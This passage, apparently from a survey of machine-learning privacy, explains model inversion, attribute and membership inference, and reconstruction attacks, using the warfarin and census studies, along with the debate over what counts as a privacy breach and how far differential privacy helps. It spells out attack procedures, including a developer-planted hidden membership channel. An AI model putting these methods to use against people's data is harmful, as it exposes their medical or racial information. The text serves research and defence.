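They tested the theory by training decision trees of different depths on 4,819 patients from the warfarin data. Deeper trees overfit more, and the attacker's advantage in inferring each gene grew with the overfitting. In a second dataset, a regression predicted how 2,416 Netflix users had rated one film from which of 17,769 others they had rated. The attacker couldn't effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film, probably because one film among so many barely changes the prediction.

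Membership inference is more directly linked to overfitting. An attacker can guess that a person was in the training data whenever a classifier predicts her label correctly. If the classifier is right about 100 per cent of members and 79 per cent of the population, his advantage is the difference, 21 percentage points. But Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can reveal membership without overfitting. They wrote a training program that hides a signal about each training record in the model's answers, where an attacker with a secret key can read it. On large enough image classifiers, this attacker had an advantage of at least 98 percentage points, while accuracy on new images fell by only 1 to 5 points. One of these models had almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The result shows that a small accuracy gap doesn't prove a model is safe, though it doesn't show that ordinary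 training has this effect, because the demonstration required a dishonest developer.

### Using a membership test to infer an attribute

Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker who can infer an attribute can build a membership test with exactly the same advantage. Converting a membership test into attribute inference reduces the advantage. Suppose the attribute has m possible values and the attacker has only a membership test. He fills in a value at random, submits the completed record to the test, and reports the value if the record passes. He picks the right value only one time in m, so his attribute advantage is the test's advantage divided by m. For a gene with three genotypes, even a perfect membership test would give him an advantage of only a third.

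The attacker does better by testing every possible value of the sensitive attribute and choosing the most common one that passes. For a regression model, the test can be a cut-off on the prediction error. An overfitted model predicts doses very closely for patients in its training data, so the attacker tries each genotype in the patient's record and keeps those for which the predicted dose is within the cut-off of her real dose.

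On the warfarin data, this attack had a larger advantage than the random version. Yeom and colleagues were surprised that it also had a larger advantage than the original 2014 attack. Some of that lead may come from how they measured it. For many non-members, no genotype passes the test, so the attacker has no answer. Each missing answer counts as a failure, which widens the gap between members and non-members. This would explain why the same attack later did worse than a constant guess in most of Jayaraman and Evans's comparisons, which measured accuracy on the people under attack.

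### Why a membership test can fail on near-copies

The attacker in the warfarin experiment inverted a regression model. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried the same approach on classifiers in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* and found that it hardly worked, even on models that were highly vulnerable to membership inference.

Zhao and colleagues traced the failure to the non-members that researchers usually use to test membership inference. These are other people from the dataset, whose records differ from every training record in many attributes. An attacker who wants to infer one attribute has the harder task of distinguishing a training record from copies of it that differ only in that attribute. Zhao and colleagues call this ability *strong membership inference*.

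One of Zhao and colleagues' datasets has 467 yes-or-no attributes about the places where users of the social network Foursquare had checked in. A neural network sorted the users into 30 groups. Zhao and colleagues flipped some attributes in training records and checked whether a membership test based on the model's error could distinguish the altered records from the originals. The test's AUC was about 0.7 with ten flipped attributes, but close to 0.5, no better than chance, with one to three. A classifier gives nearly the same output for a record and its near-copies, so the test can't distinguish them. In Wu and colleagues' terms, each attribute has little influence on the output around the training records.

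Zhao and colleagues then hid 15 attributes of each Foursquare user, choosing those most informative about the user's group to give the attacker the best chance. This left 32,768 possible records per user, and the attacker submitted all of them to the membership test. They ran three such attacks on this dataset and seven others, made from shopping records and images. To succeed, the attacker had to get every hidden attribute right or, for the numerical attributes of the images, within the right band. The largest member gap was below 0.7 percentage points. Hiding only one attribute helped the attacker slightly.

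A regression model is easier to attack than a classifier because its true label is a number. Each candidate genotype gives a different predicted dose and so a different error, whereas a classifier often predicts the correct class for every candidate. The result is therefore consistent with the successful attack on the warfarin model.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that attribute inference is impossible without strong membership inference, assuming that nobody could distinguish a record from its neighbours by how common each is in the population. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail on sparse data, such as rarely visited locations. The proof also applies it to an attacker who can query the model, although it covers only what the attacker could learn from the population distribution. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, but they don't cover every classifier.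 The survey trees of 2015 were also classifiers, and the white-box attacks on them worked far better on members of the training set. Those trees had far fewer inputs, and the attacker could also see their record counts.

An attacker may also be satisfied with getting most of the attributes right. Zhao and colleagues therefore defined *approximate attribute inference*, in which a guess counts as a success if it is close enough to the truth. By this measure, the member gap rose to as much as 16 points on the Foursquare data. It also grew with overfitting, unlike the gap for exact inference. They trained a classifier of shoppers on datasets of different sizes, with the following results.

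| Records in the dataset | Gap between training and test accuracy | Member gap, exact (points) | Member gap, approximate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 11.8 |
| 60,000 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 200,000 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

However, "close enough" was a lenient standard. For 15 yes-or-no attributes, it meant getting at least eight right, which coin tosses would achieve half the time. The attacker learns something about members as a group but can't tell which of the 15 answers to trust.

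All these figures are member gaps. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the population distribution. They note that correlations can be a privacy problem with an attacker who doesn't know it, but they leave that case out. Their "infeasibility" result therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who uses the model to learn how attributes are related in the population.

### Reconstructing a whole input

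More recent theory deals mainly with reconstructing complete inputs. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) gives a limit from information theory. Write X for a person's input and O for everything the attacker observes, including his background knowledge and all the model's answers. If his reconstruction has an average error of at most D, then

R_X(D) ≤ I(X; O)

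The left side is the fewest bits that can describe an input to within that error, and the right side is the number of bits that the observations carry about it. In the earlier example of a number from 1 to 1,000, an exact description takes about ten bits, but a model that reports only whether the number is above 500 supplies one. No attack method can extract the missing bits from that output. The inequality doesn't show how close real attacks come to the limit, and it doesn't restrict attacks that produce only a typical image of a class.

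Some attackers see more than the final output. In *collaborative inference*, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends their results to a server that runs the rest, so anyone who intercepts the transmission can try to reconstruct the input from those intermediate values. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) argues that protection depends on whether the network has reached a point where its representation of the data changes in kind, not on depth alone. At that point, the guaranteed minimum uncertainty about the input rises abruptly.

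Restricting how much information passes between layers doesn't guarantee that inputs stay private either. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fact an attacker might want, there is a model with enough layers that lets the attacker infer it every time, even if each layer passes only one bit to the next. They did not show that training tends to produce such models.

Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, returned to the question of what an attacker can do with a membership test. Someone who can reconstruct training records can obviously identify them as members, but a membership test doesn't in general allow reconstruction, because the attacker needs candidates to test. Levi and Dagan supply them by letting the attacker design the data distribution:

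1. The attacker draws up a list of N candidate records.
2. Chance picks n training records from the list, and the developer trains a model on them.
3. The attacker runs the membership test on all N candidates and reports those that pass.

The list must be long enough that random sampling rarely picks the same record twice, so its length N is set to n²/δ, where n is the number of training records and δ is a small tolerated probability of failure. The test must almost never pass a non-member, because it is applied to so many candidates. For 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates, and the test may wrongly pass only about one non-member in 10 billion. If it also identifies half the true members, the attacker recovers about 500 training records, probably with no false ones. Independently drawn records with many attributes usually differ in many of them, so the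 attacker largely avoids the near-copies that defeated the attacks on classifiers.

Levi and Dagan apply this to stochastic convex optimisation, a broad class of learning problems in which the error has no false minimum where training could get stuck. They prove that if a training algorithm is accurate on every possible distribution, and uses about as few records as that accuracy allows, then for some distribution an attacker can efficiently recover a constant fraction of its training records. The proof requires each record to have far more attributes than there are records. A hospital's patients don't come from a distribution that an attacker designed, so the theorem leaves open how much he could reconstruct from a model trained on their records.

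## Is it a privacy breach to infer an attribute from a fact about the population?

If a model's developers never had a patient's record, an attacker who uses the model to infer her genotype from her warfarin dose is relying on a fact about warfarin patients in general. Whether this breaches her privacy depends on the definition of a breach, which statisticians were debating decades before the first model inversion attack.

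### Dalenius's requirement

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure for agencies that publish statistics. In his terms, a disclosure happens if a release lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, restated the idea as a requirement: access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn otherwise. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes this as a formula. For every person i, every property P that she might have, and every release M(D) computed from a database D,

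Pr[P(i) | M(D)] ≈ Pr[P(i)]

Almost any informative table violates this requirement. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), which adopted Dalenius's definition for US agencies, says that any table about a population is likely to reduce uncertainty about its members. It warns agencies against trying to eliminate the risk completely, because they would have to withhold much of what they publish. The committee therefore treated disclosure as a risk to weigh against society's need for information. Later definitions also relaxed the requirement. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) notes that the most widely used ones, derived from work by Duncan and Lambert, let an adversary learn a "small" amount about an individual.

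### Dwork's proof

Dwork proved that no useful release can meet the strict requirement. Her example treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database provides the public with the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an adversary knows that "Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman". He can work out Gross's height from the published average, even if she isn't in the database. Without that average, he would know relatively little about her height.

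The general proof compares an adversary who has both the release and some outside information with one who has only the outside information. Dwork constructs outside information that is worthless alone but reveals a secret when combined with the release. A simplified version uses single digits:

1. Take something in the release that nobody could have predicted, such as the last digit of an average. Suppose it is 4.
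2. Take a secret about a person, also written as a digit. Suppose it is 7.
3. Add the two and keep the last digit of the sum, which is 1. Give this digit to both adversaries.

The adversary with the release subtracts 4 from 11 and gets the secret. The other adversary has only the 1. If the published digit was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, that 1 fits every possible secret equally well. The full proof also covers approximate releases, so an agency can't prevent the disclosure by adding a little noise. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

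They also call their adversary "arguably contrived". Someone must already know the secret to prepare the outside information. The theorem shows that no useful release is safe against every possible piece of outside knowledge, but not that an attacker with ordinary knowledge can infer a particular attribute from a particular model.

### Before and after, or with and without

Dwork responded by changing what a release has to guarantee. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, explain the change with the example of an insurer who doesn't know that smoking causes lung disease.

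Suppose the insurer puts every customer's risk at 5 per cent. A study then finds that the risk is 12 per cent for smokers and 2 per cent for everyone else. The insurer raises its estimate for Alice, a smoker, to 12 per cent and charges her more. Even if Alice was in the study, deleting her record before computing the results would have left the estimate at about 12 per cent. The study's release therefore changed the insurer's estimate by 7 percentage points, but including Alice's record made almost no difference to it.

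Kasiviswanathan and Smith count a release as a breach of a person's privacy only to the extent that including her record changes what an attacker believes. They let the attacker start with any beliefs about the database and update them by Bayes' rule after seeing the release. They then repeat the update as if a fixed default value had replaced the person's record. Their proof implies that, for any starting beliefs, ε-differential privacy keeps the two updated beliefs within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other, which is about 1.22 when ε is 0.1. Dwork's theorem rules out any such guarantee for the change in beliefs from before a release to after it.

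The before-and-after comparison resembles the gain over imputation, and the with-and-without comparison resembles the member gap. The second resemblance is weaker because the member gap compares different people, while Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare two versions of the database for the same person.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, make the same argument in terms of causes in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). They hold that an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's own information in the data caused it. Their example is a large American study, which they date from 1952 to 1972, that established the link between smoking and cancer. An insurer can use it to infer that a chain smoker born in the 1980s has a high risk of cancer. She won't welcome the inference, but the study cannot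 have breached her privacy, because it ended before she was born.

Kifer and colleagues also distinguish privacy from confidentiality. Informally, *privacy* is a person's ability to control access to information about herself, while *confidentiality* is an organisation's ability to prevent disclosure of what it has collected. They then use "privacy" to mean confidentiality, as is customary among computer scientists. So their conclusion means that an inference from population facts doesn't breach confidentiality. The smoker may still have lost some privacy under their informal definition.

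Gong and Meng (2020), in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*, object that the with-and-without comparison involves a release that never took place. To say what an attacker would have concluded from a database with a fabricated record, we must assume how he thinks that database relates to the real one. They prefer to compare the risk before and after the actual release.

### The argument applied to models

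Reza Shokri and colleagues brought this dispute to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They criticize model inversion, citing "Statistical inference considered harmful", a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" gives the hypothetical example of a model that reveals a strong correlation between people's visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone who learns of the correlation can infer something about a person's genome by looking at them. A valid model has to capture such correlations because it must make accurate predictions about people outside its training data. Any good sample would contain the same correlation, so the model's maker can't prevent the inference by choosing different training records or changing how the model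 is trained on them.

Shokri and colleagues apply this to the warfarin attack. They play down the small gap in its accuracy between members and non-members of the training set, because an attacker could measure that gap only if he already knew who the members were. They conclude that model inversion doesn't necessarily breach privacy, and that researchers should measure what a model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about anyone else.

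### The census exchange of 2021

The same disagreement became public over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had previously protected people's answers by swapping some households between neighbouring areas, but had decided to replace this method with a system based on differential privacy. In April 2021 it released a demonstration that applied the new system to data from the 2010 census, and invited comments.

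Christopher Kenny and colleagues, a group of political scientists and statisticians, submitted a working paper. One of their tests was whether the newly protected data could still help to predict a voter's race from her name and address. They used a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the voter's census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures:

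Pr[race | surname, block] ∝ Pr[race | surname] × Pr[block | race]

For example, suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are Black, and that a Black resident of the state is ten times as likely as a white resident to live on a particular block. The probability that someone with that surname who lives on that block is Black is then (0.4 × 10) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or 87 per cent.

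Kenny and colleagues checked the predictions against the self-reported race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina's voter file. The predictions were as accurate with the newly protected data as with the published 2010 data. They concluded in the working paper that the new data "may not provide universal privacy protection".

Ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, replied within days in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines et al., 2021). They compared the prediction to concluding that a 40-year-old smoker has a raised risk of cancer, and wrote that to call this a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". Differential privacy lets people learn patterns in a population while hiding individual records, so equally accurate predictions showed that the system worked as intended. They added that a voter's predicted race can change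 if she moves house or changes her name, so the prediction is about how names, places and ethnicity are related, not about the voter herself.

The point about moving house shows that the predictor is a general rule, but not whether applying the rule to a named voter intrudes on her privacy, because almost any inference changes when the evidence does.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, conceded that accurate predictions don't violate differential privacy, and that some of the working paper's language had been too strong. But they argued that differential privacy is only one definition of privacy, and proposed judging the release by its *absolute disclosure risk*, which here is the probability an attacker assigns to a voter's race after combining the release with everything else he knows. They compared predictions from names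 alone with predictions that also used the newly protected block data.

| Names used | Wrong without block data (%) | Wrong with block data (%) | Largest change in probability for one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 40.9 | 15.5 | 797-fold |
| First and last | 27.5 | 12.4 | 970-fold |
| First, middle and last | 19.0 | 10.2 | 1,078-fold |

With all three names, the block data changed the probability of a voter's true race by an average factor of about 2 for white voters and 14 for Asian voters. For voters in the "other" category, which includes people of two or more races, the factor was 21.5.

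The table measures what the block data adds to names, which isn't quite what the census adds to an attacker's knowledge. The Bureau also publishes the list of surnames by race that all the predictions used, so the left-hand column relies on the census too. But an attacker without this release might find out who lives in a neighbourhood from another source. The comparison also can't separate what the attacker learned from a voter's neighbours from what he learned from her own census answer.

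Differential privacy does not, in general, limit the change in probability, although Kenny and colleagues describe it as doing so. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains that proofs of such a limit need an added assumption, for example that people's records are independent. The race predictions work because neighbours' records are informative. If an attacker believes that a block is probably white and then learns from a release that nearly everyone there is Asian, his belief about each resident changes greatly, even if the release barely depends on any one resident's answer. With enough neighbours, a thousandfold change is therefore compatible with differential privacy at any ε.

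Kenny and colleagues have stronger evidence about the Bureau's aims. They cite statements by John Abowd of the Census Bureau, a co-author of Kifer's paper, that the new system was meant to protect the race people had reported. They also quote a report commissioned by the Bureau, which noted that being in the census is no secret, since everyone is supposed to be. The report advised the Bureau to worry about whether a release lets an adversary infer someone's characteristics more accurately than he could without the release, which is close to Dalenius's definition.

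But they also note that the self-reported race of about 40 million Americans is already public in the voter files of several southern states, including North Carolina. An attacker could therefore look up the race of the voters in their test instead of predicting it. The same method could reveal more about voters in states that don't publish race.

Census officials distinguished statistical inference from *reconstruction*, which means working backward from published tables to the individual records behind them, and counted only reconstruction as disclosure. In *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) replied that reconstruction is also a form of statistical inference. They added that the reconstruction experiment the Bureau used to justify the new system had not measured disclosure by comparing results with and without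 a person's record.

### When a release teaches the attacker something new

Eleven years before the census exchange, Cormode ran a similar test in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) and treated the result as a threat. He asked for the counts needed to predict a sensitive attribute from other attributes, such as how many married people work in each occupation. He added enough noise to make the counts differentially private, then used them to build a simple classifier.

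At ε between 0.1 and 1, the noise changed each count by roughly one to a few dozen people, which is enough to hide one person but barely affects patterns across tens of thousands. In a survey of 30,718 adults, the classifier was more than 80 per cent confident about the marital status of roughly a quarter of them. Across the attributes Cormode tested, up to 85 per cent of such confident guesses were correct. In a test on occupation, the classifier was about as accurate on people who had contributed nothing to the counts as on those who had contributed.

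Cormode agrees that none of this violates differential privacy, but he argues that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who has become confident of someone's secret doesn't care whether that person was in the study. And if researchers spend millions of dollars on a genetic study, an attacker who could never have afforded one can build a classifier from their published statistics for free.

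Cormode thinks earlier work assumed that such correlations don't matter or that every data user already knows them. But a release can reveal correlations that nobody knew before, as in Dwork's artificial height example. Cormode replaces the odd fact about Terry Gross with the ordinary assumption that a person's secret is related to her visible traits in much the same way as other people's are. This makes his attacker much more realistic than Dwork's, but the attacker never knows which guesses are right. Wrong guesses can also do harm, for example if one leads an insurer to refuse someone cover.

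Cormode doubts that a technical solution exists, because these correlations are often what a study is meant to find. A finding about wine and heart disease might help someone change her habits, but a healthcare provider might also use it to move her down a waiting list.

### Relatives and small groups

The line between facts about a population and facts about a person is less clear among relatives than the census dispute assumes. If one of two identical twins gives her genome to a database and the owner publishes it, everyone who knows the twins can read the other's genome too. Because the second twin gave no record, she has suffered no breach under a strict reading of Kifer and colleagues' criterion, unless her sister's record also counts as her information. If it does, a parent's or a cousin's record should count in part, and it is hard to say where to stop between a family and a whole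 ancestry group.

Differential privacy doesn't draw a sharp line between facts about individuals and facts about the population. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, because changing k records amounts to changing one record k times. With an ε of 0.1, the records of a family of four can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.5. For a village of 200 people, the limit is a factor of nearly 500 million, which is effectively no protection. A data owner can hide the influence of a few relatives, but a release that hid the influence of every large group would contain no useful statistics.

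Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014), in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, distinguish *population privacy* from *individual privacy*. Disclosing that members of a family are prone to a genetic condition might violate population privacy, while disclosing that a specific patient has it would violate individual privacy. They set population privacy aside, arguing that people can't easily protect themselves from such disclosures because others in the group can supply the information. This is a reason to leave it out of a definition that concerns each person's own record, but the disclosure may still be harmful, and people who can't protect themselves from it may need others to protect them.

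### Can the maker prevent the inference?

People in this dispute often conflate three claims: that nobody can prevent such inferences, that they aren't breaches, and that the model's maker isn't responsible for them. Each claim's truth depends on whether the correlation is already public or the attacker can learn it only from the model.

If the correlation is public, withholding the model doesn't prevent the inference. In the warfarin case, an attacker could probably have done about as well from published gene frequencies alone.

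If an attacker can learn the fact only from the model, the maker can prevent the inference by not publishing the model. Shokri and colleagues write that the maker of a model that generalises "cannot do anything", but their argument covers only how the maker chooses and uses training records. A maker can also leave out the sensitive attribute, restrict who may query the model, or give less precise answers. These measures may make the model less useful. Dwork's theorem shows that some conflict with usefulness is unavoidable in principle, but not how large it is for a given model and attribute. Whether an attacker has another source matters in practice. The attacker with only 50 hospital records learned far more from the model than he could by imputation.

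### Is the inference a breach?

When everyone already knows the correlation, the two ways of measuring a breach give the same result. The release doesn't change the attacker's beliefs about a non-member, and her record can't have affected them. The census researchers' smoking analogy fits this case best, because one more study linking smoking to cancer teaches nobody anything new about a smoker in 2026.

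When the release is the only source, the comparisons can give opposite answers, and choosing between them means choosing what to protect. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to protect the genotype itself, so the source of the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter to them. Kifer and colleagues want to protect what a person gave to the agency. Their definition lets an agency keep a promise of confidentiality and still publish statistics. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that a ban on everything Dalenius called disclosure would also stop agencies from publishing general knowledge, which is part of their job.

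That is a good reason not to use the before-and-after comparison to decide what to publish, but a weaker reason to tell a patient that she has lost no privacy when her employer works out her genotype. One can welcome the discovery that a gene affects the dose of a drug and still object when someone uses it to infer a particular patient's genotype. The attacker also needs to start from a fact about her. Anyone may notice that a man smokes, but a patient's warfarin dose is itself medical information. If the attacker got it from a pharmacy record, he had breached her privacy before he used the model, and using the model made the breach worse.

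### Is the maker responsible?

A developer who publishes a model of a well-known correlation adds little to what attackers can already do, and is hard to blame for what they infer from it. But this holds only if the likely attacker already knows about the correlation. An employer may be unable to use a correlation reported in a specialist journal until someone turns it into a model that takes a name or a dose and returns a probability.

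When the model is the attacker's only source for the fact about the population, Kifer and colleagues' own causal reasoning supports holding its maker responsible for the inference. They ask what an attacker could have inferred if the agency had replaced one person's record. He could have inferred nearly the same things, so no single record caused the inference. But one can apply the same test to the model's publication. If the maker had not published the model, the attacker could not have made the inference, so publication caused it.

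No patient can stop this inference by withholding her record, so the important decision is whether to publish the model, which is up to its maker. Publishing can still be right, since a good dosing model can prevent bleeding and strokes, and an attacker is to blame for his own misuse of it. The federal committee of 1978 said that before a release, an agency should consider factors including the sensitivity of the data, the possible harm from disclosure and the external information available. A model's maker could consider the same factors.

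The maker has to do so before the first release, because an attacker who has copied a correlation from a model or read it in a paper can keep using it even after the model is withdrawn.

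## Does differential privacy stop the inference?

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change a trained model, is often proposed for medical data. It is not explicitly designed to keep attributes private, but other researchers had used it to hide patients' diseases, details of social network profiles and visits to websites. In the second half of the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore tested whether it would also hide genotypes, and how much it might harm patients who relied on the dosing model.

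### Two private releases of the warfarin data

The study tested two published methods. The *functional mechanism* adds noise to the regression's objective, the quantity that training minimises. For a model with one attribute x and one coefficient w, the objective is the sum of the squared errors:

Σ(y − wx)² = Σy² − 2w·Σxy + w²·Σx²

Without noise, the best w is Σxy / Σx², so it depends only on those two sums. The mechanism adds random noise to both sums and then minimises the altered expression. The noise shifts the coefficient away from the real relationship between the attribute and the dose, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

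The other method, *private projected histograms*, produces artificial patient records. It sorts the real patients into cells by their attributes, after splitting numerical attributes such as age into just two bands. It then adds noise to the number of patients in each cell and generates new records from the noisy counts. Anyone can train any model on the new records.

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked the private regression with the same algorithm as before. Against the histograms, the attacker could work without a model by looking up the artificial records that matched what he knew about the patient, including her dose, and choosing the most common genotype among them. The researchers set ε to 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100, and generated 100 private releases with each method at each setting.

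At an ε of 1, the attack on the private regression guessed VKORC1 only about 5 percentage points better than guessing the most common genotype for everyone, and it did no better on members than on non-members. At an ε of 5 and above, it again did better on members. By 20, it came within 3 to 5 points of its success on the ordinary model. For CYP2C9, it did almost no better than guessing the most common genotype at any setting, as on the ordinary model.

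At every ε, the histograms revealed more about VKORC1 than the regression did. At best, the attacker was right for nearly 63 per cent of patients, about as often as the "ideal" classifier trained on the real records. Members were more exposed than non-members even at an ε of 0.25. The gap in AUC was 3.9 to 5.9 points, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary regression without privacy protection. The same ε can therefore allow very different amounts of disclosure, depending on what the owner releases.

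The histograms probably leak more partly because the artificial records preserve some of the publicly known link between race and genotype. The attack on the regression does not use this link.

### A simulated clinical trial

A wrong dose of warfarin can kill, so Fredrikson and colleagues measured how differential privacy affected harm to patients as well as prediction error. They simulated a clinical trial modelled on CoumaGen, then the largest completed trial of genetic warfarin dosing. The simulation drew patients from the validation group of 853 and followed each for 90 days in three arms, which differed mainly in the starting dose.

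| Arm | Days 1–2 | Days 3–7 | Days 8–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 mg a day for everyone | Adjusted after clotting tests | Adjusted after clotting tests |
| Genomic | Twice the daily dose predicted by the ordinary model | As in the standard arm, but scaled by the predicted dose | As in the standard arm |
| Private | Twice the daily dose predicted by a differentially private model | As in the genomic arm | As in the standard arm |

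Doctors measure clotting time on a standard scale, the international normalised ratio (INR). It is about 1 in someone who takes no anticoagulant, and the target for most warfarin patients is between 2 and 3. The simulation estimated each patient's INR with two sets of equations. The first converted the doses taken so far into a concentration of the drug in the body, and the second converted that concentration into an INR. Both depended on the patient's genotype and other characteristics, and included random variation to match the variation found in real patients in earlier studies.

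A pooled analysis of earlier studies had estimated how likely strokes and bleeds are at different INR levels. The researchers used it to find each patient's risk of a stroke, a bleed inside the skull, a bleed elsewhere and death on each simulated day. They added up the daily risks over the 90 days and divided each total by the matching total in the standard arm. A ratio above 1 means that patients would have done better on the fixed starting dose.

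With an ε of 5 or less, the private models raised the risk of bad outcomes by up to 1.26 times. The increases in strokes, bleeding and deaths were statistically significant with both methods, except for bleeding with the histograms when ε was above 1. With an ε of 20 or more, the histograms reduced all three risks compared with fixed dosing. The private regression seemed to reduce strokes and deaths, but its effect on bleeding was not significant. At those values, however, the regression gave the genotype little protection.

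Fixed dosing uses no genetic model, so it reveals nobody's genes. At the settings that hid VKORC1, it would therefore have been safer for patients than the model and kept their genotypes at least as private. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that neither method offered an acceptable ε for warfarin dosing. They wrote that future methods might do better, but that if privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds, every method of release will fail, and "restrictive access control policies may be the best answer".

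These harms are simulated and depend on how well the equations describe real patients. The benefit of the ordinary model was also uncertain, because randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improved warfarin treatment. The protection was less useful than it seems, because an attacker could probably have guessed VKORC1 about as well from race alone.

### A more accurate private model is easier to invert

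The clinical result depended on how much accuracy the two methods lost. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with *output perturbation*, which trains the regression and then adds noise to its coefficients. The noise has to be large enough to mask the effect of replacing any one record. Wu and colleagues proved that, with a penalty on large coefficients, this effect is at most a constant divided by the number of records. For a fixed penalty and a fixed ε, doubling the number of patients therefore halves the noise required.

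On the warfarin data, output perturbation gave models almost as accurate as the ordinary regression even at an ε of 0.1. The functional mechanism needed an ε of 5 to reach comparable accuracy. In the simulated trial, the output perturbation models also led to a much lower risk of stroke, bleeding and death than the functional mechanism models.

Wu and colleagues then ran the inversion attack on both kinds of model. At an ε of 0.2, the model trained with the functional mechanism had a mean squared error of 22.57, and the attacker guessed VKORC1 correctly for 35 per cent of patients, no better than always guessing the most common genotype. The model trained with output perturbation had an error of 1.82, and the attacker guessed correctly for 45 per cent. The stronger protection in the 2014 study had come largely from destroying the model's accuracy.

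The figures for output perturbation come from an idealised version. The researchers tuned its settings on the patients' data without counting the tuning towards ε, so it doesn't strictly meet the differential privacy guarantee. A version that meets the guarantee, with settings chosen in advance, was about as accurate and as easy to invert.

All the patients in this attack came from the validation group, so the 45 per cent success rate applies to people whose records weren't in the training data and whom differential privacy isn't meant to protect. The rate is still lower than the roughly 55 per cent that the 2014 attack achieved on the same group with the ordinary model, so the remaining noise apparently gave some protection.

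That protection shrinks as the dataset grows. In another test, with ε fixed at 0.5, Wu and colleagues increased the share of the available training data they used from 10 to 90 per cent. The model's error fell from 5.05 to 2.9, and the attacker's success rose from 36 to 40 per cent.

To explain this, they assume that the best possible model for the task is vulnerable to inversion, and that a model becomes more vulnerable as its accuracy approaches that of the best one. If so, a differentially private training method that needs less and less noise as the data grows will eventually produce a vulnerable model, however small ε is. The second assumption is only an intuition, but it fits the warfarin results. Differential privacy is a property of the training process, so it doesn't guarantee that the resulting model resists inversion.

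The follow-up therefore resolved one of the two conflicts that the 2014 study had found. A consortium could use differential privacy to give its patients a strong formal guarantee and still publish a model that works well for dosing, but the guarantee would not keep that model from linking doses to genes.

### What the guarantee limits

A short derivation shows what differential privacy does promise about attribute inference. Let p be the probability that an attack correctly infers a patient's genotype when her record is in the training data, and q the probability when someone else's record has replaced hers. The attacker works only from the model and from facts he already has, so the guarantee for the model also covers his answer. The probability that he is right can change by a factor of at most e^ε, and so can the probability that he is wrong:

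p ≤ e^ε · q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p)

Rearranging the second inequality gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − q), and the attacker's success can't exceed the lower of the two limits.

If the attack would be right 55 per cent of the time without her record, it can be right with it at most 59 per cent of the time when ε is 0.1, 83 per cent when ε is 1, and 99.7 per cent when ε is 5. For people drawn at random from the same population, replacing a person's record with a stranger's makes that person a non-member. The inequalities therefore limit the member gap on average over such draws.

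Differential privacy doesn't limit q. If the model captures a strong link between gene and dose, q is high for everybody, and a small ε only ensures that p is close to q. The guarantee is most useful against attacks that depend on memorised records, such as the white-box attack on the survey trees. It does little against the warfarin attack, where the gap between members and non-members was already small.

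Some recent work nevertheless describes differential privacy as a defence against attribute inference. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) shows that differential privacy limits the success rate of such attacks, and that the limit falls as ε shrinks. It also shows that a developer can get the same limit by applying the guarantee only to the sensitive attributes instead of to whole records. But the limit can never fall below the success rate the attacker could achieve from prior knowledge alone.

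The limit above depends heavily on how much the attacker already knows. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows every record in the dataset except the target's, and how likely each possible value of her record is. It proves a limit of the same form, in which q is this attacker's success before he sees the release. Assuming such a strong attacker is the cautious choice for protecting a record, but he has little left to learn about the population.

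The warfarin figures show what this assumption leaves out. Suppose that someone with all the other patients' records could infer VKORC1 correctly 63 per cent of the time, about as often as the "ideal" classifier. With an ε of 0.1, the guarantee caps every attacker's success at about 67 per cent. An attacker who knows only the marginal distribution is right 36 per cent of the time. The model could raise this to 63 per cent, a gain of 27 points, without breaking the guarantee.

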